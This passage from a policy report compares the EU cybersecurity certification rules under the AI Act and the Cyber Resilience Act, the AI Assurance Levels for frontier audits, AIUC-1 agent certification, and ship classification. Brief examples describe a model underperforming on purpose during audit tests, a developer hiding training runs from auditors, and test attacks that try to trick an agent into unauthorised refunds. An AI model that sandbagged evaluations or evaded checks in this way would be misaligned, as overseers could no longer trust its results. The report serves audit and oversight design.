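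The EUCC, the scheme most relevant to software, uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security. Its rules, as reproduced on the website Glama, allow certificates only at the substantial and high levels. The law firm BCLP's article *The Cyber Resilience Act is rewriting the rules of digital products safety* puts the maximum validity at five years, with a possible extension. It says a substantial certificate takes several months to obtain and a high one takes longer.

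### What the certificate proves under the AI Act

An EU cybersecurity certificate has no effect under other EU laws unless those laws provide for it. The AI Act does so in Article 42(2), the current text of which is on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 42*. If a high-risk AI system has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme, the system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers them.

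Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness, but the presumption does not cover them, as stated in Recital 122 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). For example, a system that ranks job applicants could be very hard to hack and still rank them inaccurately.

The presumption applies only to schemes "the references of which have been published" in the EU's Official Journal. The EUCC is a Commission regulation, so its text has appeared there. But the phrase might require a separate notice that lists the scheme for the AI Act, as happens with harmonised standards. A company that plans to rely on Article 42(2) should settle with the authorities whether such a notice is needed before it pays for an evaluation.

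Article 42(2) also sets no minimum assurance level. If a future scheme allowed self-assessment, a developer's own statement at the basic level could create a presumption of compliance for a high-risk system. This cannot happen under the EUCC, which has no basic level. ENISA and the Commission should rule out self-assessment in any scheme that developers of high-risk AI are likely to use.

Article 42(2) covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to general-purpose models. Ashdown has to protect its frontier model against theft, and it could show the AI Office a certificate for the hardware that stores the model's weights. The office might find this persuasive, but the certificate would not create a presumption of conformity.

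### How a certificate can replace a notified body

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, before its main requirements, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). As under the AI Act, a certified product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that its certificate covers.

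It can also remove the need for a notified body. This requires a certificate at the substantial level or above, under a scheme that the Commission has named in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The saving depends on the type of product:

| Type of product | Without a certificate | With a qualifying certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The manufacturer can assess the product itself | The certificate can serve as proof instead |
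| Important, class I, such as smart door locks | The manufacturer can assess the product itself if it fully applies recognised standards or specifications; otherwise it needs a notified body | No notified body for the requirements covered |
| Important, class II, such as firewalls | Notified body | No notified body for the requirements covered |
| Critical, such as smartcards | Notified body, unless the Commission has made certification compulsory | No notified body for the requirements covered |

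A manufacturer of firewalls gains the most from a certificate, because without one it would always need a notified body to assess the product. A certificate saves little legal work for the manufacturer of an ordinary product, who would need another reason to pay for one.

Customers may give manufacturers a reason to obtain a higher-tier certificate. The Cyber Resilience Act stops member states from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for selling a compliant product, but lets any public or private buyer demand stricter security for its own purposes. A firewall manufacturer could therefore undergo one evaluation to obtain a "high" certificate, use the certificate in place of the notified body's statutory assessment, and show it to a bank that insists on penetration testing.

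The two decisions stay separate even here. The certifier decides whether the firewall meets the scheme's requirements. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the firewall's compliance with the law, including any part the certifier did not examine.

The Commission can make the voluntary certificate compulsory for critical products. It must first assess the effect on the market and whether member states are ready, and an appropriate scheme must be available. If certification at the "substantial" level became compulsory, a certificate at that level would show only that a product met the legal minimum, and a manufacturer would need a "high" certificate to stand out.

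### One product under both laws

Suppose Ashdown sells software that manages electricity companies' internal networks and uses AI to isolate faulty equipment before it becomes dangerous. Assume that this makes the software a high-risk system under the AI Act and an important product in class I under the Cyber Resilience Act.

For a high-risk system, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers cybersecurity as well. Important and critical products are an exception, so that they do not escape outside scrutiny. If the AI Act would let Ashdown carry out the assessment itself but the Cyber Resilience Act would require a notified body, Ashdown must use a notified body for the cybersecurity requirements.

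In February 2028, Ashdown obtains an EUCC certificate at the substantial level for version 4.0. In this example, the Commission has named the EUCC in a delegated act, and the scheme satisfies the AI Act's publication condition. The evaluator examined user accounts, encryption, software updates and activity logs. Ashdown left the AI model out of the evaluation to save time.

| Requirement | Does the certificate cover it? | What Ashdown still has to do |
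|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: account security, encryption, updates and logs | Yes | Record the certificate in its technical documentation |
| Cyber Resilience Act: permanent deletion of customers' data | No | Hire a notified body, or fully apply a recognised standard |
| Cyber Resilience Act: protection of the model against tampering | No | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act: handling of vulnerabilities after sale | Only the procedure for receiving reports | Prove the rest, then handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period |
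| AI Act: cybersecurity | Only where it matches the evaluator's work | Prove the rest, including resistance to poisoned training data |
| AI Act: accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight | No | Assess these itself |

Ashdown can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement through Article 42(3), which the AI Omnibus added. The AI Act deems the software to comply if it meets all the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and Ashdown's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The certificate would then supply part of the evidence for the declaration, which would establish compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of both laws.

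This second way requires more than the certificate. Ashdown's risk assessment has to consider attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make the model fail). The evaluator did not examine the model, so Ashdown needs other evidence on both.

### When the software changes

Ashdown releases three updates after the evaluation. Version 4.1 fixes a flaw in the login page. The Cyber Resilience Act does not normally treat a security fix as a substantial modification. But if the flaw might affect the software's compliance with the scheme, Ashdown has to tell the body that issued the certificate.

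Version 4.2 adds a chat box in which engineers can type instructions to the AI. This gives attackers a new way to attack the system, and the Act lists a new input feature as an example of a likely substantial modification. Ashdown has to verify compliance again and, where the Act requires it, go through a new conformity assessment. The presumption of conformity does not extend to the chat box because the old certificate does not cover it.

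Version 4.3 has the same features as 4.2 but a retrained model. Whether this is a substantial modification depends mainly on whether the update has increased the cybersecurity risk or changed the nature of the hazard. To find out, Ashdown would have to repeat its attacks on the model and compare the results. Reading the code would not be enough, because a retrained model may be easier to fool even if the surrounding software is identical.

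The certificate remains valid after this last update because it never covered the model. Developers will often have to choose between a longer-lasting certificate that proves nothing about the model, the part most likely to behave unexpectedly, and one that covers the model but may be out of date when it arrives. With a 26-week evaluation and a new model every six weeks, Ashdown would replace the model four times before receiving the certificate and about 43 times during the certificate's five-year life.

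Certifying a product in layers can reduce the problem. The EUCC has rules for evaluating "composite" products, which rely on another product that has its own certificate. Ashdown could certify the secure hardware that holds its model weights, which might not change for years, and evaluators could build on that certificate whenever Ashdown replaced the software running on the hardware. This should work well against theft. It would not help much against adversarial inputs, because attackers send them through the system's normal interface and don't need access to the hardware.

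Ashdown would also need new proof of compliance for copies it sold after the certificate expired, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies its requirements to each copy of a product when it goes on the market. Earlier copies would not need a new certificate, but Ashdown would still have to handle their vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years. For a copy sold in the certificate's fourth year, that duty could continue for about four years after the certificate expired.

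### What a scheme for AI would need

The EUCC is a general scheme for IT products, and its methods suit conventional security functions better than trained models. An evaluator can test whether software encrypts a file by checking the file. It is much harder to decide how many adversarial inputs a model should resist at the substantial level, or how long the evaluator should spend looking for them. The check for publicly known vulnerabilities is also awkward for models, because a flaw in ordinary software usually has a patch, while a published way to bypass a model's safeguards may work on many models and have no complete fix.

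A scheme for AI would need to specify which attacks to try, how much effort to spend on each and which changes to a model require another evaluation. It should also state which parts of Article 15 its certificates cover. Otherwise, each developer would have to work this out alone, without knowing whether the authorities would agree. ENISA's *Product Security and Certification* lists demonstrating a presumption of conformity as a possible benefit of EU schemes, so an AI scheme should be designed for this purpose from the start.

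Either the Commission or a group of national authorities can ask ENISA to draft such a scheme. ENISA then has to set up a working group and consult interested parties before the Commission can adopt the result. ENISA must review each scheme at least every five years, which is too slow to keep a list of attacks on AI models up to date. The scheme should therefore set out the general method and leave the list to guidance that experts can update every few months.

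### The proposed revision

The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, proposed on 20 January 2026, would replace the 2019 Act. It would keep the certification framework but exclude suppliers that the Commission lists as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2*. Authorities would also have to withdraw certificates those suppliers already held. A company could then lose its presumption of conformity because of who controls it, even if its product is as secure as before.

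That part of the proposal may not survive. The list would depend on the Commission first designating certain countries as cybersecurity concerns. Kitson (2026) reported on 3 December, in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, that member states had abandoned that power. Without it, the exclusion would need a different legal basis.

BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026), from a European employers' federation, argues that certification should stay voluntary, affordable and market-driven. Affordability matters especially where a manufacturer can choose between a certificate and a notified body's assessment, because if its customers do not ask for the certificate, it will choose whichever is cheaper.

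The 2019 Act will remain in force for some time. In April, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* that the provisional timetable had a European Parliament committee voting in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a final text, so a developer that applies for a certificate now will almost certainly do so under the existing rules.

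## Private assurance levels: AAL-1 to AAL-4 and SOC 2 with AIUC-1

The assurance levels in EU cybersecurity certificates describe how thoroughly an evaluator examined a product. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for audits of frontier developers, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AIUC-1, a separate scheme owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies individual AI agents. AIUC also sells insurance for agents. In October AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced plans to pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' report on a company's controls. No law requires any of these, but they show how auditors could draw two conclusions from one body of evidence.

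### What an auditor can conclude at each level

An AAL indicates how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. The auditor becomes more confident by seeing more of the company and taking less on trust.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off | Partial view inside key systems, sample logs, and the ability to remove every safeguard | Full access to all models, training data and detailed computing records | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, plus weights, data and settings |
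| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, written statements and a few interviews | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee | The same for several independently chosen teams, with short-notice inspections |
| Main methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities and limited red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Repeating some of the company's own tests, harder red-teaming, and checking that customers get the audited model | Continuous monitoring, research on models' internals, and review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and whistleblower bounties |
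| Example of a conclusion | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | There was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company is obeying agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
| Possible deception | Auditor largely accepts the company's word | Auditor assumes no active deception | Auditor can detect most concealment, but not sabotage of the monitoring | Auditor looks for deliberate deception by a well-resourced company |

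A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

Suppose Ashdown, the invented developer, has secretly trained a model for cyberattacks. At AAL-1, Ashdown signs a statement about its training and the auditor accepts it. At AAL-2, the auditor samples logs and computing records, which may expose careless bookkeeping but cannot reveal a run that Ashdown left out of the records. At AAL-3, the auditor compares the computing power Ashdown had with the amount it recorded using. With 50,000 chips, Ashdown had 36 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If its records explain only 31 million, it has to account for the other 5 million. A determined company could falsify the records at their source, so at AAL-4 the auditor also tests the logging system and the chips, and destroys a few chips to look for tampering.

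The lower levels are better suited to catching honest mistakes. If Ashdown reports 40 internal tests and 4 contain serious errors, an AAL-2 auditor who repeats 8 at random has a 61% chance of picking at least one with an error. An AAL-1 auditor repeats none of them, although their own tests might reveal the same danger.

Higher levels also leave less room for abstraction errors. Besides overlooking a risky internal model, an audit can miss that a new tool or a looser filter has made an unchanged model more dangerous, or that components that are safe separately are unsafe together. It can also miss that a company with a well-guarded public service has left its model weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without its safeguards. AAL-1 rules out few of these errors, and AAL-2 rules out more, partly because the auditor confirms that the audited version is the one in use.

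### Why AAL-1 is the baseline and AAL-2 the next goal

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally, mainly because auditors can already work at this level. Some recent assessments have reached it, and they provide better evidence than a company's self-assessment. But their conclusions go out of date quickly and cover little of the company beyond what was assessed. Under the standards of some other fields, such a short engagement would not count as an audit.

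They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. An AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence and can catch negligence, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice. The extra cost is easier to justify where a mistaken audit would do more harm.

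AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and in January neither was technically feasible. The paper projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and that, if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Anthropic's decision to give METR staff access to its internal tools suggests that at least one leading developer is now willing to allow much of what AAL-2 requires, though access alone is not enough for an AAL-2 audit.

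A goal binds nobody, so the paper also recommends eight steps to improve audits and increase demand for them:

- Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should fund public assessments of audit quality.
- Policymakers should create a government-backed body to oversee auditors.
- An accreditation programme should certify auditors at different tiers and in different specialties.
- The law should protect good-faith auditors and safety researchers who follow best practice.
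- Governments should settle whether insurers can exclude AI risks from their policies.
- Public buyers should require frontier AI audits.
- Philanthropists, governments and AI companies should fund research that makes AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible.
- The leading companies should take part in early pilots of both levels.

The steps on insurance and public buying matter most for a voluntary certificate, because they would give developers a commercial reason to go beyond the legal minimum. Two of the paper's 48 authors work for AIUC and several work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and these groups could gain from more auditing. This is a reason to examine the case for demand more carefully, though it does not undermine the technical descriptions of the levels.

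### A legal level with a higher voluntary level above it

A law could require an audit at one AAL while a voluntary certificate attested a higher one. This is an inference from the framework of Brundage and colleagues, who do not propose the arrangement themselves. In their framework, an AAL-2 auditor gets all the access an AAL-1 auditor gets, and more, so one team working at AAL-2 could gather the evidence for both the AAL-1 and AAL-2 conclusions.

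| Subject | Evidence for the legal conclusion (AAL-1) | New access for the voluntary certificate (AAL-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Private tests through the programming interface | Partial access to the model's internals, to check whether it underperforms on purpose |
| Safeguards | Tests with safety filters on and off | Removal and examination of every safeguard |
| Ashdown's own tests | Ashdown's written statements | Logs and materials for repeating a sample |
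| Training | Ashdown's written statements | Samples of data, logs and computing records |
| Release decisions | Organisation chart and interviews about reporting lines | Decision records and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff |
| Other systems | None | Access to other key systems |

The team might finish the AAL-1 work in April, file the legal report and keep working towards the certificate until August. If the team discovers in June that the model underperformed on purpose in the April tests, the legal report is misleading. A law that allows this arrangement should require the auditor to correct the report.

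Extending a shared audit to AAL-3 would be much harder. At that level, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, so a team paid by Ashdown could not simply continue. AAL-3 also requires several years of continuous monitoring, which the team could not recreate afterwards. AAL-4 requires several teams to verify the company independently, which one shared inspection cannot provide.

Even the combination of AAL-1 and AAL-2 does not fit every law. An AAL-1 audit cannot detect gaps between documents and practice, so an Illinois auditor checking whether a developer has followed its framework needs something closer to AAL-2 for the subjects the law covers. To go beyond that audit, a voluntary certificate in Illinois would have to cover more of the company, apply stricter criteria or reach AAL-3. A law that requires only AAL-1 should limit the audit to what AAL-1 can establish, such as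 whether outsiders running standard tests can find a dangerous capability.

### What SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examine

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) criteria as the framework that licensed independent accountants use to assess controls over organisations' information systems. Security is always in scope, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company's managers describe the system and assert that the controls are suitable. An accounting firm then tests the controls and gives its opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months.

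The AICPA is taking comments on a new version of the criteria until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for describing the system. Anyone reusing a SOC 2 report as evidence will need to check which version the accountants applied.

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, including misuse for chemical or biological weapons. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it applies to a particular agent or product.

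Suppose Ashdown sells a customer-service agent that can issue refunds of up to $200. The accountants doing the SOC 2 examination might ask who can change the limit and check whether a sample of past changes was properly approved. The AIUC-1 auditor would inspect the configuration that enforces the limit and the log of the agent's actions. AIUC itself would try to trick the agent into refunding $2,000. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses a similar example of an unauthorised refund.

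### Who signs, and what fieldwork they can share

| Part of the joint offering | Who does the work | Who signs the result |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 examination | Licensed accounting firm | The firm signs the opinion, and Ashdown's managers make their own assertion |
| Review of AIUC-1 controls | Outside auditor approved by AIUC | The auditor attests to the findings |
| Technical tests for AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC reports the results |
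| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, after reviewing the evidence | AIUC |

One accounting firm can do both the SOC 2 examination and the review of AIUC-1 controls. The AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria but does not sign either result. Schellman (2026), an accounting firm that specialises in technology, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit the customer-service company Cresta. Accreditation here means approval by the scheme's owner rather than by a separate accreditation body.

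The two parts may share less fieldwork than their pairing suggests. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that holds the certificate, explains that AIUC designed its standard to avoid duplicating SOC 2. A firm doing both could probably reuse its system description, some interviews, and evidence on access rights, change approvals and incident response. SOC 2 has no equivalent of AIUC-1's test attacks on the agent, so sharing does not reduce that work. Sensiba expects savings from overlapping controls, particularly on governance and data security, but only discusses companies that seek several AI certificates at once.

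Both assessments are voluntary, so the offering is not yet a shared audit, but the same structure could be used for an audit required by law. Ashdown could hire one firm for both its Illinois compliance audit and its AIUC-1 controls review. The firm would sign the Illinois report, and AIUC would sign the certificate. The firm would need experience with frontier safety as well as accounting, and much of the Illinois work would concern the frontier model and Ashdown's organisation rather than the refund agent.

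Schellman lists both "certification guidance" and independent evidence collection among its services. Schellman could explain the criteria to Ashdown without harm, but if it designed the refund limit, it would later be auditing its own work, which California's AB 1405 prohibits in the audits it covers.

### Retesting every quarter

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. This requirement does not apply to the SOC 2 examination. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so two certificates from the same year may reflect different requirements.

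Quarterly tests can catch a fault sooner than annual tests. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the average wait until the next test is about six and a half weeks, compared with 26 weeks for annual tests. But if Ashdown updates its agent every two weeks, AIUC will test only about one version in six. In its consultation response, AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an AI system after any material change to its model, prompts, tools or permissions. Adding that rule to the certificate would cover many of the versions that quarterly tests miss.

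A clean result also has statistical limits. Suppose AIUC tries 3,000 attacks and none succeeds. If real attackers used similar methods, their success rate would probably be below 0.1% (at 95% confidence). An attacker who tried 10,000 times could still expect up to 10 successes. Real attackers will also invent methods the tests do not include, and Ashdown cannot use this calculation to estimate how often those would succeed.

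### Which audits are complete

Brundage and colleagues reported early pilots of AAL-1 work in January. No developer appears to have published an audit with an AAL label, so the framework is still largely untested as a way to communicate with buyers.

AIUC-1 has more of a track record. KPMG, the accounting firm, had one of its own AI agents certified, and it names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* covers another customer-service company. The AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of corporate security leaders who help shape the standard, has grown this year from about 60 members to more than 250. This suggests buyers are interested, though joining a consortium is a much smaller commitment than refusing to buy uncertified products.

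The closest precedent for the joint offering is Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI tools to auditors. In May it announced an AIUC-1 certificate in addition to its existing SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It obtained these before the joint offering existed, so its case does not show how much work the pairing saves. No company appears to have announced a completed joint engagement since October.

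Most of these certified companies sell products rather than develop frontier models. Their certificates can show that an agent has suitable limits and resists known attacks, but a buyer should not infer from them that the developer of the underlying model protects the model's weights or tests its unreleased systems.

### Whether the levels measure safety or access

An AAL measures confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the company's safety. An auditor with full access for three years could be very confident that Ashdown's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, but most of their example conclusions are favourable because companies may fix problems before an auditor publishes. If published reports are usually favourable, buyers may come to treat "AAL-3" as a safety rating.

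Confidence in a result is worth measuring separately from the result itself. In an earlier example, Ashdown's model failed a voluntary limit of 1% by answering 3% of dangerous requests. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would make the auditor more certain that the true figure was about 3%, but it would not bring the model closer to 1%. A certificate should therefore state the criteria, the result and the AAL. A higher AAL alone does not show that a developer has met a stricter safety standard.

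Good access can also produce poor evidence, because an auditor may have a model's weights but no reliable way to interpret them. The framework partly addresses this by attaching methods to each level, but some of those methods are still being researched. Until they work, an auditor should not claim AAL-3 just because the company has given full access.

### How buyers could misread a narrow certificate

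Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when an auditor leaves major risks out of scope. The marketing of the joint offering could encourage this mistake. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. But an AIUC-1 certificate usually covers specific products. If Ashdown sells five agents and certifies one, the certificate provides little evidence about the other four.

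It may not cover the certified agent as a customer uses it, either. For example, a bank could raise the refund limit to $20,000 and connect the agent to its payment system. AIUC says that a provider's certificates do not by themselves prove that a customer's deployment is under control, and that no certificate guarantees safety.

Certificate holders reply that the details are available to anyone who asks. Fin tells buyers to read the audit report and check which product it covers, which version of the standard the auditor used and how the agent performed. The Cloud Security Alliance registry describes AIUC-1 as covering "a specific AI system or product". These details should be enough for a large company's security team. Smaller buyers may see only the badge, which certified companies can display in a website footer. AIUC could easily reduce the confusion by putting the product's name and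 the date of its latest test on the badge.

The report will not reveal a weakness in AIUC's own tests. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", but it conducts the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate. If its attacks miss a common flaw, every certified agent could have that flaw. AIUC's insurance business gives it some reason to test hard if it bears part of the losses, but its certification business grows as more companies pass. An independent laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests with different methods and publish how often its results differed from AIUC's.

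## Ship classification: one survey for the class certificate and the state certificate

In shipping, the same surveyors have done both private certification and legal inspection for decades. A classification society is a private organisation that publishes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against them and issues a class certificate to each ship that passes. Insurers expect ships to have a class certificate, and an owner's choice of society often affects the type and cost of cover, according to a University of Greenwich blog post. Societies also work for flag states, the countries that register ships. In this role, they can carry out the inspections that international conventions require and issue the safety certificates, called statutory certificates.

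### From insurance grades to legal requirements

Ship classification began in 1760, when insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to have ships assessed independently, according to *Classification societies* (2022), a paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). The assessors graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and its equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, giving rise to the expression "A1". Today a ship is either in class or out of it. IACS members class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

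Class rules cover the strength of the hull and the reliability of essential systems such as propulsion, steering and power. The conventions cover some of the same subjects, as well as lifeboats, firefighting and pollution. The main safety convention, SOLAS, requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a classification society that the flag state recognises, or equivalent national standards. It also lets the flag state delegate inspections to a society, which then acts as a "recognised organisation". Many flag states lack the staff to inspect ships all over the world. Some delegate nearly everything, whereas Germany delegates only narrowly defined duties, according to Deutsche Flagge's page *Classification societies*.

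SOLAS makes the private rules part of the legal minimum, so basic class is not a voluntary higher tier like the one in California's June bill. Shipping's voluntary higher tier consists of additional class notations, which show that a ship meets optional criteria, some of them stricter than the normal class rules.

### How one survey supports both certificates

Suppose an invented bulk carrier, the *Wren*, has a survey anniversary of 15 April.

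1. The owner chooses a society that the flag state has authorised, selects any extra notations and pays for the work.
2. While the shipyard builds the *Wren*, the society reviews the plans, sends surveyors to the yard and to the factories that make key parts, and attends the sea trials. It then issues the class certificate in its own name and the statutory certificates on the flag state's behalf.
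3. Each year, between 16 January and 15 July, a surveyor examines the hull and machinery and watches some tests. On the same visit, the surveyor can check items that only the statutory certificates cover, such as lifeboats.
4. About halfway through each five-year cycle, the surveyor carries out a more thorough intermediate survey. The renewal survey at the end of the cycle can take several weeks and includes measurements of the hull's thickness.
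5. If the *Wren* passes, the surveyor endorses both sets of certificates. If there is a defect that can safely wait, the society sets a deadline for repairing it.

The visits coincide because many flag states use the Harmonised System of Survey and Certification, which puts most statutory surveys of cargo ships on a five-year cycle. Where class rules and the conventions cover the same item, the society can use the class survey result as evidence for the statutory certificate.

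One measurement can therefore support several conclusions. Suppose a plate in the *Wren*'s hull was 20 mm thick when new. The class rules let it lose 4 mm to corrosion, but an optional notation allows only 2 mm. If the plate now measures 17 mm, the *Wren* stays in class and keeps its statutory certificate but loses the notation. If it measures 15 mm, the owner has to repair it to keep any of the three.

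IACS members generally refuse statutory work on ships they do not class. The main exceptions are certificates for safety management and security, because an owner may want one management system for a fleet that several societies class. This policy keeps the evidence in one place, but a careless survey then usually undermines both certificates.

### When a ship loses class

If the *Wren*'s owner misses the annual survey, the society automatically suspends the ship's class after 15 July. If the suspension lasts more than six months, the society withdraws class. In both cases it informs the flag state, publishes the news and tells any insurer that asks. The flag state then generally invalidates the statutory certificates for construction and equipment, so the *Wren* can no longer legally make international voyages.

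The flag state makes the legal decision, but it will usually have little independent evidence on which to disagree. This is easier to justify in shipping than it would be for a voluntary AI certificate. The *Wren* has failed to show that it meets rules SOLAS treats as a minimum, whereas an AI developer that loses a higher-tier certificate may still comply with the law.

An owner facing expensive repairs might try to move to a more lenient society, a practice called "class hopping". The rules on changing society are designed to prevent this. The old society must hand over the ship's history, including overdue surveys and repairs, and the new one cannot issue certificates until those surveys and repairs are done. If a ship has lost class or is changing society for safety reasons, the new society must also give the flag state a chance to say whether a full inspection is necessary.

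### Rules for the societies

These rules on transfers appear in the *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), which the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted to put the requirements for societies in one document. It took effect on 1 January 2015. A society must not design, build, own or maintain the ships it inspects for a flag state, or depend substantially on one company for its revenue. It must use surveyors who work only for it, with a limited exception for radio surveys.

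The code also requires an accredited outside body to certify the society's quality management system. Every year, the society must carry out "vertical contract audits", which follow a particular job in detail and include watching the work in progress. These could reveal, for example, that a surveyor signed for measurements nobody took, which a review of written procedures would miss.

The code's weak point is oversight by flag states. They must verify that their societies comply, but the section on how to do so is only guidance. A flag state with few inspectors may know much less about a society's work than the society does.

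The EU added penalties through *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), which also limits European flag states to societies that the European Commission has recognised. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years, together with the member state that requested its recognition. It can also inspect any ship a recognised society classes, whatever flag the ship flies, so societies must write the Commission's right of access into their contracts with shipowners.

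The Commission can fine a society for serious or repeated failures, up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the regulated work over the previous three years. The Commission must withdraw a society's recognition if the society tries to get an insurer or anyone else to cover the fine, or if repeated and serious failures make the society an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment.

The regulation also requires societies, in appropriate cases, to agree on conditions for accepting each other's certificates for materials, equipment and components, using the most demanding standards as the reference. If one society has certified a pump, another can accept the certificate instead of testing the same model again. A society that finds the pump does not match its certificate can refuse to allow it on board, but must immediately tell the other societies why.

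This duty does not extend to whole ships. A pump has a fixed design and a limited function, so a second society can tell fairly easily what the first one tested. The nearest AI equivalent is probably a secure chip or data centre rather than a model.

### What port inspections reveal

Countries also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports. These inspections provide a check on classification societies, and neither the shipowner nor the flag state controls them. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports that inspectors in a group of European countries and Canada carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships 688 times, a rate of 4.18%. When a society is responsible for a defect serious enough to justify detention, the inspectors record the defect against that society.

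According to the published figures, societies were responsible for 101 of the detentions in 2025, or about 15%, although one detention may count against more than one society. Most detentions therefore had other causes, such as poor maintenance between surveys. The table shows detentions attributed to selected societies over three years.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to the society | Rate | Paris MoU rating |
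|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.60% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.03% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.66% | Low |

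The Bulgarian Register's rate is about 28 times DNV's. Some of the difference may arise because a society that classes older ships has more defects to miss. But the gap is large, and the figures exclude defects for which the society was not responsible, so a flag state or insurer has good reason to look closely.

A society can have a detention rate well above average and still avoid a low rating, because Paris MoU compares its rate with a 2% benchmark and adds a margin for chance. With *N* inspections, a society gets a low rating only if its detentions exceed 0.02*N* + 0.5 + 1.645√(0.02 × 0.98 × *N*). For the Bulgarian Register's 273 inspections, the limit is about 10, so its 11 detentions put it just over. The International Naval Surveys Bureau's detention rate is about six times the 2025 average of 0.43%, but it is rated medium because its detentions don't exceed its limit of 17.

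A margin for chance is sensible, but a 2% yardstick is lenient when the average is so much lower. Paris MoU itself reports that serious defects attributed to societies remain elevated and that the quality of some societies has measurably declined, although this has not yet changed the ratings. It plans to introduce a new rating method in July 2027.

Port inspections also miss ships that pass through a country's waters without calling at a port. Paris MoU is increasingly concerned about ships that do this in its members' waters and may be unsafe. It also warns about false flags and fraudulent certificates, and wants the world's port inspection groups to tackle them together.

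### The *Erika*, the *Prestige* and the limits of immunity

When a certified ship sinks, victims may sue the classification society as well as the owner. The society may then claim sovereign immunity, the principle that one country's courts do not judge another state's exercise of its public powers. It argues that it was acting for the flag state when it issued the statutory certificates.

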